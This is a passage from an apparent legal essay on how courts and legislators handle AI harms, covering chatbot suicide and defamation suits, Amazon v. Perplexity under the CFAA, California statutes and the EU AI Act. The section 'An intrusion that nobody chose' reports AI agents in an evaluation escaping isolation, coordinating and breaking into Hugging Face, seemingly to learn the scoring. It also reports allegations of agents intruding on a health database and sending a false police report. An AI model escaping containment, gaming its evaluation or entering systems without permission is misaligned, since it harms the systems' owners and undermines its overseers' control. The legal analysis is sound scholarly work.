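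Conway also had little precedent to rely on. She cited a 2022 ruling by a Florida trial court, which had treated Lyft's app as a product after a Lyft driver hit someone, and a recommendation in a lawsuit against the dating app Grindr. She noted in a footnote that no judge had adopted the recommendation before the parties ended that case. A judge who follows Conway will therefore be relying indirectly on weak authority.

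### Whether a chatbot's words are speech

The defendants mainly argued that the First Amendment barred every claim. Conway agreed that Character.AI could rely on its users' right to receive speech, but wrote that she was "not prepared to hold that Character A.I.'s output is speech" at that stage. The companies had compared their chatbots to video game characters and social media posts, which the Constitution protects, without explaining how they were similar. Conway drew on Justice Amy Coney Barrett's separate opinion in *Moody*, the 2024 social media case, in which Barrett questioned whether a platform that lets an AI tool decide which posts to remove has made an expressive choice of its own.

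Some free speech advocates objected strongly to the ruling. FIRE's case page, *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, calls the analysis cursory and says the First Amendment has barred similar claims against other media for decades. AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) argues that the ruling is wrong.

The critics are right that once Conway had accepted that the case was about users' right to receive words, it should have mattered less whether a human had chosen them. A reader may have much the same interest in a text even if it is anonymous or computer-generated. But Conway wanted to see evidence before deciding whether chatbot output is protected, which is roughly what Schauer recommends for a first case. Even if the output is protected, that would not necessarily defeat a claim that the app should have checked a child's age.

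Two less noticed parts of the order could matter more for other AI systems. Conway found that the defendants owed Sewell a duty of care because they had released something that created a foreseeable risk they could control. That test comes from a 1992 Florida case about an underground power cable and is not specific to chatbots. She also allowed a claim that Google had aided and abetted the harm. Garcia alleged that Google's staff had studied the dangers of the underlying model, and that Google had supplied the chips and cloud services the app needed to run. Conway found that a Supreme Court ruling in favour of Twitter did not apply, because Twitter offered its services to anyone, while Google had tailored its services to one customer.

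The order binds nobody outside the lawsuit, and Conway herself could decide the next case differently. The companies had no automatic right to an immediate appeal, so the case went on. On January 7, 2026, a court filing showed that Garcia had settled with Character.AI, its founders and Google. Duffy reported for CNN that the defendants had also settled four other cases in New York, Colorado and Texas, and that the terms were not immediately available. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* reports that the court dismissed the case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the deal or show good cause to reopen the case. An appeals court is therefore very unlikely to review Conway's reasoning.

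In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, Goldman expected the order to bring more lawsuits, whatever happened in this one. He thought early wins like Garcia's might give plaintiffs false hope, or that plaintiffs' lawyers might overwhelm the AI industry.

### The lawsuits over ChatGPT

More lawsuits followed. Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in San Francisco in August 2025 after their 16-year-old son Adam killed himself. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) lists claims for wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence. It also reports an allegation that OpenAI can cut off users who ask for copyrighted material but chose not to do the same in conversations about self-harm. This is a promising argument in product law because it identifies a safer design that the company already had. OpenAI denied responsibility,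 arguing in part that Adam had misused ChatGPT in breach of its terms.

In November 2025, the two firms behind Garcia's case asked the California courts to bring together eight suits over ChatGPT. Their petition describes product defects rather than bad advice: a memory that stores intimate details, human-like mannerisms, excessive agreement with the user, a tendency to prolong conversations and constant availability. This approach fits Conway's distinction, but the same lawyers had already used it against social media companies.

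The Superior Court of California's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026), issued on February 3, coordinated twelve cases. OpenAI had supported coordination and Matthew Raine had opposed it. Judge Stephen Murphy paused all twelve until the courts assigned a trial judge, and barred further argument in the meantime over whether the complaints stated a valid claim. Raine's case, one of the first over whether ChatGPT is a defective product, now had to wait for the others.

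Coordination also affects how precedent will form. The lawyers wanted it partly to avoid inconsistent rulings, because appeals courts had decided little about chatbots. But inconsistent rulings help later judges, who can compare the reasons, as Rachlinski argued. Under the order, one trial judge will decide the shared questions and one appeals district will review those decisions. A published opinion from that district would bind every trial judge in California.

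Orders reported since then have mostly concerned procedure or temporary protection. In April 2026 the federal judge Richard Seeborg refused to halt a lawsuit about whether ChatGPT contributed to the death of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and then himself. One of the twelve state cases is about whether it contributed to his mother's death. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports that Seeborg had "substantial doubt" that the state case would settle every issue in the federal one. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026) reports that on the same day a San Francisco judge, Harold Kahn, ordered OpenAI to keep an alleged stalker's account locked until a hearing in May.

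A woman widowed by the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University has also sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan it. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* describes the company's motion to dismiss, which says it could not have known what the gunman planned. The widow replied that the First Amendment does not protect OpenAI, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. A second federal judge in Florida may therefore have to answer the question Conway postponed, and can ignore her reasoning.

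On October 14, 2026, the attorneys general of eight states, including Arizona and West Virginia, also filed separate suits against OpenAI. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, found large identical passages in the complaints, which the same lawyers had helped to bring. Florida had sued in June, so nine state courts will consider many of the same claims. Later judges should have several opinions to compare, though on one set of arguments. The states mainly allege that OpenAI claimed its products were safe when they were harmful. A state can win on that theory without showing that ChatGPT is a product, but as with the FTC's deception cases, the theory reaches only companies that promised too much.

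### An accusation the reader did not believe

In 2023 Frederick Riehl, a journalist who writes about guns, asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving a gun rights foundation. ChatGPT wrongly replied that the suit accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzling from the foundation. Riehl, who sat on the foundation's board, found the answer suspicious and worked out within 90 minutes that it was false. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation.

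The trial judge in Gwinnett County, Georgia, refused to dismiss the case in January 2024 and gave no reasons. In May 2025, after both sides had gathered evidence, Judge Tracie Cason granted OpenAI summary judgment, a ruling without a trial when the undisputed facts allow only one result. She ruled on three independent grounds, which Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age* and Goldman's *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* both set out.

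Her first ground was that the answer was not defamatory, because a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken it as fact. OpenAI had repeatedly warned users that ChatGPT makes mistakes. Riehl, who did not believe the answer, knew from experience that ChatGPT could produce "flat-out fictional responses", and his version's training data ended before the lawsuit began.

Cason also ruled for OpenAI on fault. Walters argued that OpenAI was negligent to release a system it knew would produce false statements. She rejected this as strict liability rather than negligence, because it would make the company liable for every error however careful it had been. Walters had offered no evidence of what a careful company would have done differently. She also found that he was a public figure, so under *Sullivan* he had to show knowing or reckless falsehood. OpenAI's expert testified that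 the company had made industry-leading efforts to reduce errors, and Walters did not rebut him.

Cason's last ground was that Walters had suffered no loss, as he admitted under oath, and had not requested a retraction, which Georgia law requires a plaintiff to do before seeking punitive damages.

*Walters* binds no other judge, and it is unclear how much later courts could take from it. If the first ground depends on Riehl's disbelief, it applies to very few readers. If it depends on the disclaimers, it could apply to nearly everyone who uses ChatGPT, and Goldman writes that such lawsuits would then be pointless. The narrower reading seems better. A newspaper could not escape libel law by printing a notice that some of its stories may be false, and a company that advertises a useful source of information expects people to believe most of it.

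*Sullivan* is also awkward to apply here. The 1964 justices were thinking of editors, who can know that a particular claim is false or doubt that it is true. Nobody at OpenAI had seen the sentence about Walters before Riehl did. If general efforts to reduce errors are enough to avoid liability, a public figure could hardly ever win a case over a chatbot's first false statement, but would have a stronger case if the company had ignored a complaint.

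Goldman thinks little can be learned from the case because it was so weak. It may also be an example of the selection that Galanter described. Meta took only months to settle a 2025 suit by the activist Robby Starbuck, whom its chatbot had falsely linked to the attack on the US Capitol. Character.AI and Google settled with Garcia after losing most of their motion. Walters's case, in which he had no losses and the reader did not believe the accusation, went to judgment. A few cases cannot prove a pattern, but lawyers defending chatbot companies can already cite a final judgment, while Garcia's lawyers won only an interim order.

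### An airline and a search engine

Two decisions outside the United States went against the company. In November 2022, after his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced bereavement fares. It told him he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduction within 90 days. The chatbot also linked to another page of the website, which said that the airline did not give reductions after travel. Air Canada refused to pay.

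Moffatt complained to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, an online body for small claims. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), tribunal member Christopher Rivers found that the airline had negligently misled him and awarded about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees. The airline had suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. Rivers called this "a remarkable submission" and held that the company was responsible for everything on its website. He saw no reason why Moffatt should have known to check one part of the site against another.

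The tribunal's decisions bind only the parties. *Moffatt* became famous anyway, largely because of the airline's argument, but its facts were unusually favourable to the customer. The airline was describing its own fares, so it knew the truth, and the customer relied on the answer when he spent money. Riehl, by contrast, had asked a general-purpose system about other people's affairs and noticed the mistake.

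In June 2026 the Munich Regional Court granted an injunction against Google over AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above its search results. The summaries had falsely linked two local publishers to scams, according to *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026). Under German law, a search engine that merely lists other people's pages is normally liable only after a complaint about an obvious violation. The court held that the summaries were Google's own content and not protected search results (Tech Times, *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable*, 2026).

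The reasoning is sensible, since the false sentence need not appear on any of the linked pages. In 2013 Germany's highest civil court similarly ruled that Google's autocomplete suggestions were its own content, but made Google liable only once the company knew of a violation. An obvious question for an appeal is whether that condition also protects AI summaries, since a duty to correct errors would burden Google much less than liability for each one.

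Stanciuc (2026), in *Google is liable for its AI Overviews, German court rules*, writes that the decision could affect every AI answer engine if it holds. It is a trial-level ruling, and Google has said it will appeal. American courts may consider the same issue in a stronger case than *Walters*. Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar company, sued Google in 2025, claiming that it had lost customers because an AI Overview falsely said the state's attorney general was suing it. If its evidence holds up, Wolf River can show that readers believed the statement and that it suffered a measurable loss, neither of which Walters could show.

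### Laws on the same harms

California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, took effect in January 2026. Garcia had campaigned for it. The law covers systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations, but not customer service bots like Air Canada's. A company must tell users that they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person could think otherwise, and must have a procedure for responding to suicidal thoughts, such as referring the user to a crisis line. If it knows that a user is a minor, it must also remind that user to take a break at least every three hours and take steps against sexually explicit content. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for the greater of actual damages or $1,000 per violation.

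The law addresses some of Garcia's complaints closely, but its extra duties apply only when the company knows that a user is a minor, and she alleged that the app did not check. A company that never asks users' ages may find it easier to claim that it did not know. The three-hour interval may become as outdated as the 180-day threshold for stored email. But the law's duties add to those under existing law, so judges can still decide that a company should have done more.

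California passed another statute in the same session, AB 316, which stops anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a lawsuit by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. This makes Rivers's answer to Air Canada a statewide rule for every kind of AI system. Defendants can still raise other defences, including that their conduct did not cause the harm.

The AI LEAD Act, a bill that Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would give a national answer to the question that Conway partly answered. It would classify AI systems as products and let injured people sue in federal court for defective design, failure to warn and breach of an express promise. States could keep stronger protections. Two weeks before the bill was introduced, Garcia (2025) testified before a Senate subcommittee, attaching filings from her case and criticising chatbot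 memory that "captures a psychiatric profile of our kids". If the bill has not passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

Like many of the statutes Schauer and Zeckhauser collected, the bill grew out of a shocking case and a sympathetic witness. But its text is much broader than SB 243's and would cover AI systems that have nothing in common with a companion app. That breadth protects it against becoming obsolete, but it also means Congress would be choosing a framework for all AI with teenagers and chatbots in mind.

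### The person in the middle

Nearly all the early disputes have the same structure, though they look very different. The table shows who read the chatbot's text and who was harmed in each case.

| Dispute | Who read the text | Who was harmed | Furthest reported stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Moffatt* | A customer | The same customer | Final award |
| *Walters* | A journalist | The radio host it named, who admitted no loss | Summary judgment for OpenAI |
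| *Garcia* | A 14-year-old user | The same user | Motion to dismiss mostly denied, then settlement |
| Munich | People using Google | Two publishers | Injunction, with an appeal announced |
| *Raine* | A 16-year-old user | The same user | Coordination with other cases |
| Soelberg (state case) | An adult user | His mother | Coordination with other cases |
| Florida State shooting | The gunman | The people he shot | Motion to dismiss |

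In every row, a consumer product generated text, and any harm came through what a human reader believed or did. The judges therefore mainly ask whether the reader should have believed the text, whether the text is speech, whether a warning was enough, and whether the reader's own act breaks the chain of causation. These questions matter much less when an AI system sends a payment, changes a database or instructs another system, because nobody reads anything before the damage happens. A disclaimer shown only to the user also doesn't warn other people who may be harmed.

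The decisions here also do not address a business that built its service on another company's model and cannot tell which company caused the failure, though the claim against Google in *Garcia* came close to raising that situation. They do not cover a model whose weights anyone can download and alter, or a harm spread among so many people that no single victim has a reason to sue.

Complaints have begun to include some of these facts. Iowa's suit against OpenAI has a separate count over the company's testing of autonomous agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks instead of only answering questions. In November 2026 four advocacy groups sued five AI companies in San Francisco under California's unfair competition law. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) alleges that agents acting without human control broke into an Australian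 government healthcare database and sent a false report to the Philadelphia police.

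## AI agents: a 1986 hacking statute and the first agent cases

An AI agent can do harm without anyone reading what it writes, for instance by entering a computer system whose owner wants to keep it out. The main American law on such intrusions is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which Congress passed in 1986 with human hackers in mind. In August 2026 a federal appeals court applied the Act to an AI agent for the first time, in a dispute about shopping on Amazon. A few weeks earlier, agents that OpenAI was testing had broken into another company's systems. The break-in is much closer than the Amazon case to what Congress meant by hacking, but the Act's wording fits it badly.

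### Access "without authorization"

The Act punishes anyone who intentionally accesses a protected computer "without authorization", or who "exceeds authorized access", and obtains information from it. Congress defined "exceeds authorized access" but never defined "authorization" or "access". This did little harm at first, because the 1986 Act mainly protected government and bank computers and hardly anyone doubted who the intruders were. In 1994 Congress let victims sue under the Act, and in 1996 it extended the Act to computers used in interstate commerce, which now means nearly anything connected to the internet. It left both words undefined each time. Dickinson, a legal scholar, treats the Act as a warning against technology-specific statutes.

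The first famous defendant was Robert Morris, a graduate student who in 1988 released a program that copied itself from one machine to another. He meant it to spread unnoticed, but it multiplied so fast that it disabled thousands of computers. An appeals court upheld his conviction in 1991, holding that prosecutors had to prove he intended to enter computers without authorization, but not that he intended the damage.

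Later courts extended the Act beyond intruders. In 2006 Judge Richard Posner held that an employee who wiped his work laptop before leaving to start a rival business had lost his authority to use it when he became disloyal. In 2008 prosecutors charged a Missouri woman over a fake MySpace profile used to deceive a 13-year-old neighbour, who killed herself. They argued that breaking the site's terms of service made the access unauthorized. A jury convicted her of misdemeanours, but the judge threw out the verdict. In 2012 the Ninth Circuit, which covers California and eight other western states, rejected this broad reading, noting that it would put employees at risk of prosecution for playing games on an office computer.

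The appeals courts' disagreement gave the Supreme Court a good reason to intervene, which it had lacked for years with *Zeran*. Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, had looked up a number plate in a police database in return for about $5,000 from a man who was secretly working with the FBI. Bound by its own precedent, the Eleventh Circuit held that he had exceeded his authorized access. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), six justices disagreed. Justice Barrett compared the question to a gate that is either up or down. Van Buren was allowed into the database, so he did not violate the Act by using it for a bad purpose. In a footnote, she left open whether a contract can close a gate or only a technical barrier can.

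### When the user agrees and the website objects

An agent that works for a user raises a different problem, because the user has let it into a site whose owner wants it out. The leading precedent is *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016). Power ran a website that collected a person's contacts from several social networks in one place. Its users let it into their Facebook accounts, and it used that access to send promotional messages to their friends. Facebook sent Power a cease-and-desist letter and blocked its IP addresses, but Power switched to new ones.

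The Ninth Circuit held that Power broke the law by continuing after the letter. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) summarizes the rule as allowing a platform to revoke a third party's access even if users have shared their passwords. The judges compared Power to someone who borrows the key to a friend's safe deposit box and then brings a shotgun to the bank, which can ban him even if the friend objects.

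The same court ruled more favorably for hiQ Labs, a company that copied public LinkedIn profiles to predict which employees might leave their jobs. In 2022 it concluded that access to pages open to everyone was probably not "without authorization". But Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder?* (2026) reports that the trial court then found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, and the case ended with a $500,000 judgment and a permanent injunction against hiQ. A website owner that loses under the hacking statute may still win under contract law.

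### The shopping assistant

Perplexity, an AI company, makes Comet, a web browser that runs on the user's own computer. The browser's optional Assistant can shop for the user, including inside a password-protected Amazon account. The Assistant sends screenshots of the browser to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for the next step. The browser then exchanges data with Amazon.

Amazon had told Perplexity before Comet's release that it would not allow AI products in its store. Perplexity declined to make the Assistant identify itself in the short text that browsers send to websites, which would have let Amazon block it. After technical barriers and a cease-and-desist letter failed, Amazon sued in November 2025 under the 1986 Act and a similar California statute. On March 9, 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction, an order that applies while a case continues.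 She called the question close but found, in a natural application of *Power Ventures*, that Amazon had refused permission and that its customers could not give permission for it.

At the appeal hearing in June, Judge Eric Tung said one could describe the user as "giving the key to Perplexity", which then enters Amazon's computers. "Much of this case turns on the proper analogy," he added, according to a news report republished by Stockopedia. Riley (2026) reported in *9th Circ. Fears Unknowns In Amazon's Fight With Perplexity AI* that a panel member also worried about "unintended consequences" if the court let the injunction stand.

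On August 4, 2026, the Ninth Circuit vacated the injunction in *Amazon.com Services v. Perplexity AI*, in an opinion by Judge Milan Smith. To win, Amazon had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed its computers without authorization, obtained information and caused at least $5,000 in losses. The panel decided that Amazon would probably fail to show that Perplexity had "accessed" its computers. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) explains the reasoning.

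- Perplexity's servers did not communicate directly with Amazon's servers. Only the user's browser did.
- Perplexity did not enter Amazon's computers through the Assistant either. Receiving screenshots and sending instructions was not enough, because the user was the one entering, with the Assistant's help.
- The Assistant could not be the one entering, because the Act applies to "whoever" accesses a computer, which means a person. Smith wrote that the Assistant "is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes".

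The panel also relied on the rule of lenity, under which courts resolve unclear criminal statutes in favour of the defendant. Because the Act has the same meaning in civil and criminal cases, Amazon's own customers might, on its reading, be guilty of helping Perplexity gain unauthorised access. The California claim failed for the same reason as the federal one. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), Amazon's evidence of harm was also weak, and included a complaint that the Assistant might not choose the best price for a customer.

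The panel was still bound by *Power Ventures*, so it had to distinguish the case. In 2016 the judges had argued about authorization and assumed that Power was the one accessing Facebook, which left the question of access open for the panel to decide ten years later. Power's own systems had also caused messages to appear on Facebook without going through a user's machine.

### Which person

The statement that the Assistant is not a person settles little, though it got most of the attention. The definition of "whoever" that Smith quoted, from a federal chapter on firearms, includes companies, so either Perplexity or its customer could qualify. The choice between them depended largely on the route the data took.

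Whose computer contacts the server cannot be the whole test. Suppose a criminal takes over a stranger's laptop and uses it to enter a bank's computers. The criminal's own machine never contacts the bank, yet the criminal broke in, not the laptop's owner. The customers in *Amazon* are different because they asked for the shopping. Smith seems to have seen the difficulty, since he left open whether Perplexity might, on other facts, "exercise control" over the Assistant in a way that amounts to entering Amazon's servers. He did not say how much control that would take. In comments added to McCarthy's (2026) post *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, Goldman expects inconsistent decisions and high legal costs while courts work out where to draw the line.

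The table gives the likely position in the Ninth Circuit for four designs, three of them based on its rulings.

| How the system works | Closest ruling | Likely result under the 1986 Act |
|---|---|---|
| An assistant in the user's browser follows instructions from the company's servers | *Amazon v. Perplexity* | The user accesses the site, so the company is not liable |
| The company's servers log in with the user's password after the site has objected | *Power Ventures* | The company accesses the site without authorization |
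| The company's servers copy pages that need no login | *hiQ* | The company accesses the site, but probably not without authorization |
| An agent enters a private system that no user asked it to enter | None | Unsettled |

A shopper would hardly notice the difference between the first two designs. Wilson Sonsini advises companies to avoid direct connections between their servers and the websites their agents use, so the ruling may influence how engineers build agents even if courts never extend it. The ruling gives companies a reason to run agents on users' computers, whether or not that is safer.

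The ruling is also awkward for users, because the panel named them as the people who access Amazon even though it wanted to protect them from prosecution. Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* argues that the decision shifts liability instead of removing it, and that a company could now threaten its own customers. *Van Buren* should protect most of them from the hacking statute, since customers are allowed to enter their own accounts. Contract claims are the more realistic risk, because a footnote in the ruling preserves Amazon's power to control access through its terms of service.

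Smith limited the decision. "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI," he wrote. He expected the law to change as the technology did, and said the opinion applied to the technology only as the filings described it. He also left open whether other claims, including tort claims, might succeed. The Supreme Court made a similar reservation in *Knotts*, which later let it narrow that beeper ruling without overruling it.

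The panel's account of the facts may also be revised, because it ruled on a preliminary record. It said that EFF, which supported Perplexity, had described the system "most clearly". *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (MediaPost, 2026) reported that the Ninth Circuit left the ruling in place on September 10. Eleven days later, according to *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026), Amazon filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of telling the appeals judges something that its own servers contradicted. If Amazon proves that, a trial judge could reach a different result without disagreeing with Smith about the law.

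Amazon also began blocking Muse, Meta's new AI assistant, and told its users that unauthorized agents violate its conditions of use. Constantin notes that both moves rely on contract law rather than hacking law. LinkedIn eventually beat hiQ under contract law too.

### An intrusion that nobody chose

In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, reported in August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated with one another, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored. Anthropic then checked its own records and admitted that its models had done something similar. Pixel Envy's *Who Is Legally to Blame for Autonomous A.I. Hacks?* also includes Meta among the companies with such incidents.

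It is easier here than in *Amazon* to identify who accessed the computers. No customer had sent OpenAI's agents, so OpenAI is the obvious candidate. Authorization also looks simple, since Hugging Face had not given anyone permission to break in, but it would be harder to judge in a less dramatic case. In *Power Ventures*, the company received a letter ending its permission. A website cannot send such a letter to the maker of an agent it has not noticed, and an agent that finds a working password may gain access without anyone having decided whether it should.

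Intent is the main obstacle to charges under the Act. Congress chose the word "intentionally" in 1986 partly to protect people who stumble into someone else's files. Morris wrote a program to enter other people's computers, so his intent was clear even though the program did far more than he wanted. Nobody at OpenAI is known to have wanted its agents to enter Hugging Face. Techdirt reports a general view that charges are unlikely, partly for this reason.

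A company has no mind, so courts look to the intent of its people. *Law-Following AI* makes the general point that the law regulates corporations by regulating the humans who act for them. If 700 employees had broken into Hugging Face to get a better result for OpenAI, prosecutors could normally have attributed their intent to the company. If the agents are tools, as Smith held in a different setting, their apparent motives do not count, however well METR documented them. Calling an agent a tool can make its maker harder to prosecute than an employer whose staff did the same thing. That seems backwards, since the company designed the test and was in a better position to stop the break-in.

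The Anthropic incident shows that treating an agent like an employee would not always settle the question of intent. In some of the tests, the models had been told that everything around them was simulated, but because of a configuration error it was not. A person who believed they were in a simulation would probably not intend a real intrusion. To apply the same reasoning to a model, a court would have to decide whether the model believed anything and how to prove it.

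Alston & Bird (2026), a law firm, points to the doctrine of willful blindness, under which a defendant who deliberately avoids confirming the facts can count as knowing them. The doctrine would cover a company that suspected its agents were getting out and chose not to check, but not one that was only careless. It is a way to prove knowledge, whereas the Act's provision on obtaining information requires intent. It may matter more for later incidents, since a company that repeats a test after a break-in will find it harder to say that it suspected nothing.

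The Act also offers little help to victims of carelessness, because since 2001 it has barred private suits for negligent software design. A company that loses data because someone else's agent had poor safeguards would therefore have to rely mainly on state tort law, which can impose liability even if no one intended the intrusion.

### Foreseeable harm

California sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026. According to the *Los Angeles Times*, the state alleges that OpenAI endangered the public by building AI without safeguards and that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result. The suit is less than three weeks old, and no court has tested these allegations.

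A claim about foreseeability avoids most of the trouble with the 1986 Act, because a judge can look at what the company's staff did beforehand without finding a person who chose the intrusion or deciding whether an agent can have intentions. *OpenAI Breach Puts Every AI Agent Deployer on Notice*, by the security company ImmuniWeb, says that the safety filters OpenAI uses in its released products were switched off for the evaluation. That may be a reasonable way to find out what a model can do, but it makes containing the test more important. The state would still have to show what a careful developer would have done, and there was little established practice to compare OpenAI with. Judge Cason rejected Mark Walters's negligence claim partly because Walters offered no evidence on that question.

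California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars defendants from answering such claims by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The statute refers to harm to the plaintiff, so it is less certain how it applies to a suit the state brings on behalf of the public.

AB 316 does not create a new claim or make anyone strictly liable, and defendants can still dispute whether they could have foreseen the harm or argue that others were at fault. Suppose a shop uses an agent that a software firm built on another company's model, and the agent deletes a supplier's database. None of the three could defend itself by blaming the agent. But the shop could argue that its instruction was harmless, the software firm could argue that the model behaved in a way nobody had seen before, and the model's developer could argue that the software firm removed the model's safeguards. A jury would have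 to divide the blame among them.

AB 316 also has no effect on the federal hacking law. A prosecutor who charges a company under the 1986 Act must prove that someone intended the access, and a state law about civil defences cannot stop the company from contesting that element of the crime. For civil claims, however, AB 316 should remain fairly useful because it does not depend on how an agent works or how capable it is. The harder question is what a company should have foreseen, and the answer will change as more agents do unexpected things.

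## Statutes written for AI: early drafts, thresholds and postponements

California's AB 316 removes one defence and leaves the rest of the law on AI accidents to judges. The European Union's AI Act is far more ambitious, because it sets rules for AI in general and applies them before anyone has sued. Legislators added a second set of rules during the negotiations, after ChatGPT appeared. Two years after the Act became law, they postponed its largest group of duties before it had begun to apply.

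### Sorting AI by intended use

The European Commission proposed the Act in April 2021. Smuha, in *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council of June 13, 2024*, calls it "product safety legislation at heart". EU rules for toys, lifts and medical devices set requirements that manufacturers must meet before selling a product, and these depend on what the product is for. The proposal treated AI the same way. It banned a few practices, such as social scoring by public authorities. Uses that could seriously affect people's safety or rights counted as high-risk, and anyone selling a system for such a use would have to manage its risks, check its training data, document how it worked and allow for human oversight. For some other systems, including chatbots, companies would only have to tell people that they were dealing with a machine, and most software would face no new requirements.

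This suits a program with one purpose, such as ranking job applicants, because its maker knows what it is for and can test it on applications. But a large language model can draft a poem, rank applicants or explain a court summons, and its developer may not know how customers will use it until they do. Under the 2021 text, a company that turned the model into a recruitment tool would have borne most of the duties, even though it could not have inspected the training data or corrected the model's faults.

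Member governments had begun to discuss general-purpose AI by late 2021, and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022 it became one of the hardest issues in the negotiations. In June 2023 the European Parliament voted for binding duties on developers of what it called foundation models. That November, France, Germany and Italy proposed that developers regulate themselves through codes of conduct. The compromise of December 2023 kept the classification by use and added separate duties for providers of general-purpose AI models. They must document their models and give information to the companies that build on them, with some exceptions for open-source models. If a model carries "systemic risk", its provider must also test it for serious dangers, reduce them and report serious incidents. Algolia's *Article 52a*, an intermediate draft, places the new rules between Articles 52 and 53 of the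 older scheme.

### The threshold of 10^25 operations

The Act classifies a model as having systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", and presumes that it does if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single additions or multiplications). A common rule of thumb for estimating this number for a language model is to multiply its parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model) by the tokens (word fragments) in its training text, and then by six. By this estimate, a model with 200 billion parameters would need about 1.2 × 10^25 operations to train on 10 trillion tokens, just above the threshold, and 9.6 × 10^24 to train on 8 trillion, just below it.

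The European Commission says the threshold is meant to capture the most advanced models at a given time, and estimates that a training run of this size costs tens of millions of euros. A fixed number will not keep capturing only those models. If the price of computation halves every two years, a run that costs €40 million today will cost €5 million in six years, and fairly ordinary developers will exceed the threshold. Better training methods also produce equally capable models with fewer operations, and models can become much more capable through the computation they do while answering, which does not count as training. Anyone updating the number has to decide whether cheaper chips, which are a reason to raise it, matter more than better methods, which are a reason to lower it.

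A provider whose model is above the threshold can argue that it poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk. The European Commission's *Article 51*, a consolidated text of the provision as of 27 July 2026, still sets the threshold at 10^25, but requires the Commission to amend it when necessary, for example because of better algorithms or more efficient hardware.

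### What the Commission can change without new legislation

The Commission would change the threshold by a delegated act, a rule it adopts under a power the legislators have given it. The act takes effect unless Parliament or the Council of member governments objects within three months, and either can extend that period by another three. The power runs for five years from August 2024, then renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council opposes the renewal.

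The Commission can also amend the list of high-risk uses, which covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. A new use must fall within one of these areas and pose a risk at least equal to that of the uses already listed. Adding a ninth area or a new prohibited practice requires legislation.

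To prompt these changes, *Article 112* of the Act requires the European Commission to check the lists of high-risk uses and prohibited practices every year. By August 2028, the Commission must also report on whether to add new areas, and by August 2029 it must report on the Act as a whole.

The first yearly check was the European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026). Officials consulted governments, received 547 responses from companies and other groups, and reviewed 3,791 incidents in a database that the OECD compiles from news reports. Almost half of the incidents fell outside the Act or under other EU laws, and about 30% deserved closer study. Most of the governments consulted thought it too early to change either list. The prohibitions had only just begun to apply, and the high-risk duties had not yet begun.

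One government asked whether therapy chatbots that do not count as medical devices should be classified as high-risk. The Commission answered that most of them matched none of the listed uses, that some of the worst might already be illegal, and that it would monitor the rest. The eight areas were written with recruiters, banks and border guards in mind, and a companion app like the one in *Garcia* is hard to fit into any of them, so making such apps high-risk would probably take new legislation.

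Another government suggested banning AI systems intended to develop malware. The Commission thought other laws covered the risk and added the idea to its list for monitoring. A ban that depended on a system's intended purpose would probably not have covered the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, because nobody is known to have intended the break-in.

The review also relied on old information. The Commission published it in May 2026, but it covered incidents only up to May 2025. Even a yearly review, which is fast for a legislature, is slow compared with the pace of AI development.

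### The Digital Omnibus

Companies usually follow technical standards to show that they comply with EU product rules. The standards for high-risk AI were late, and many governments were late in choosing the authorities to enforce the Act. In November 2025 the Commission proposed amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI. Talks between Parliament and the member governments failed on 29 April 2026, but the two sides reached a deal on 7 May, according to AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026*. The amendments came into force on 27 July, six days before the first high-risk duties would have begun.

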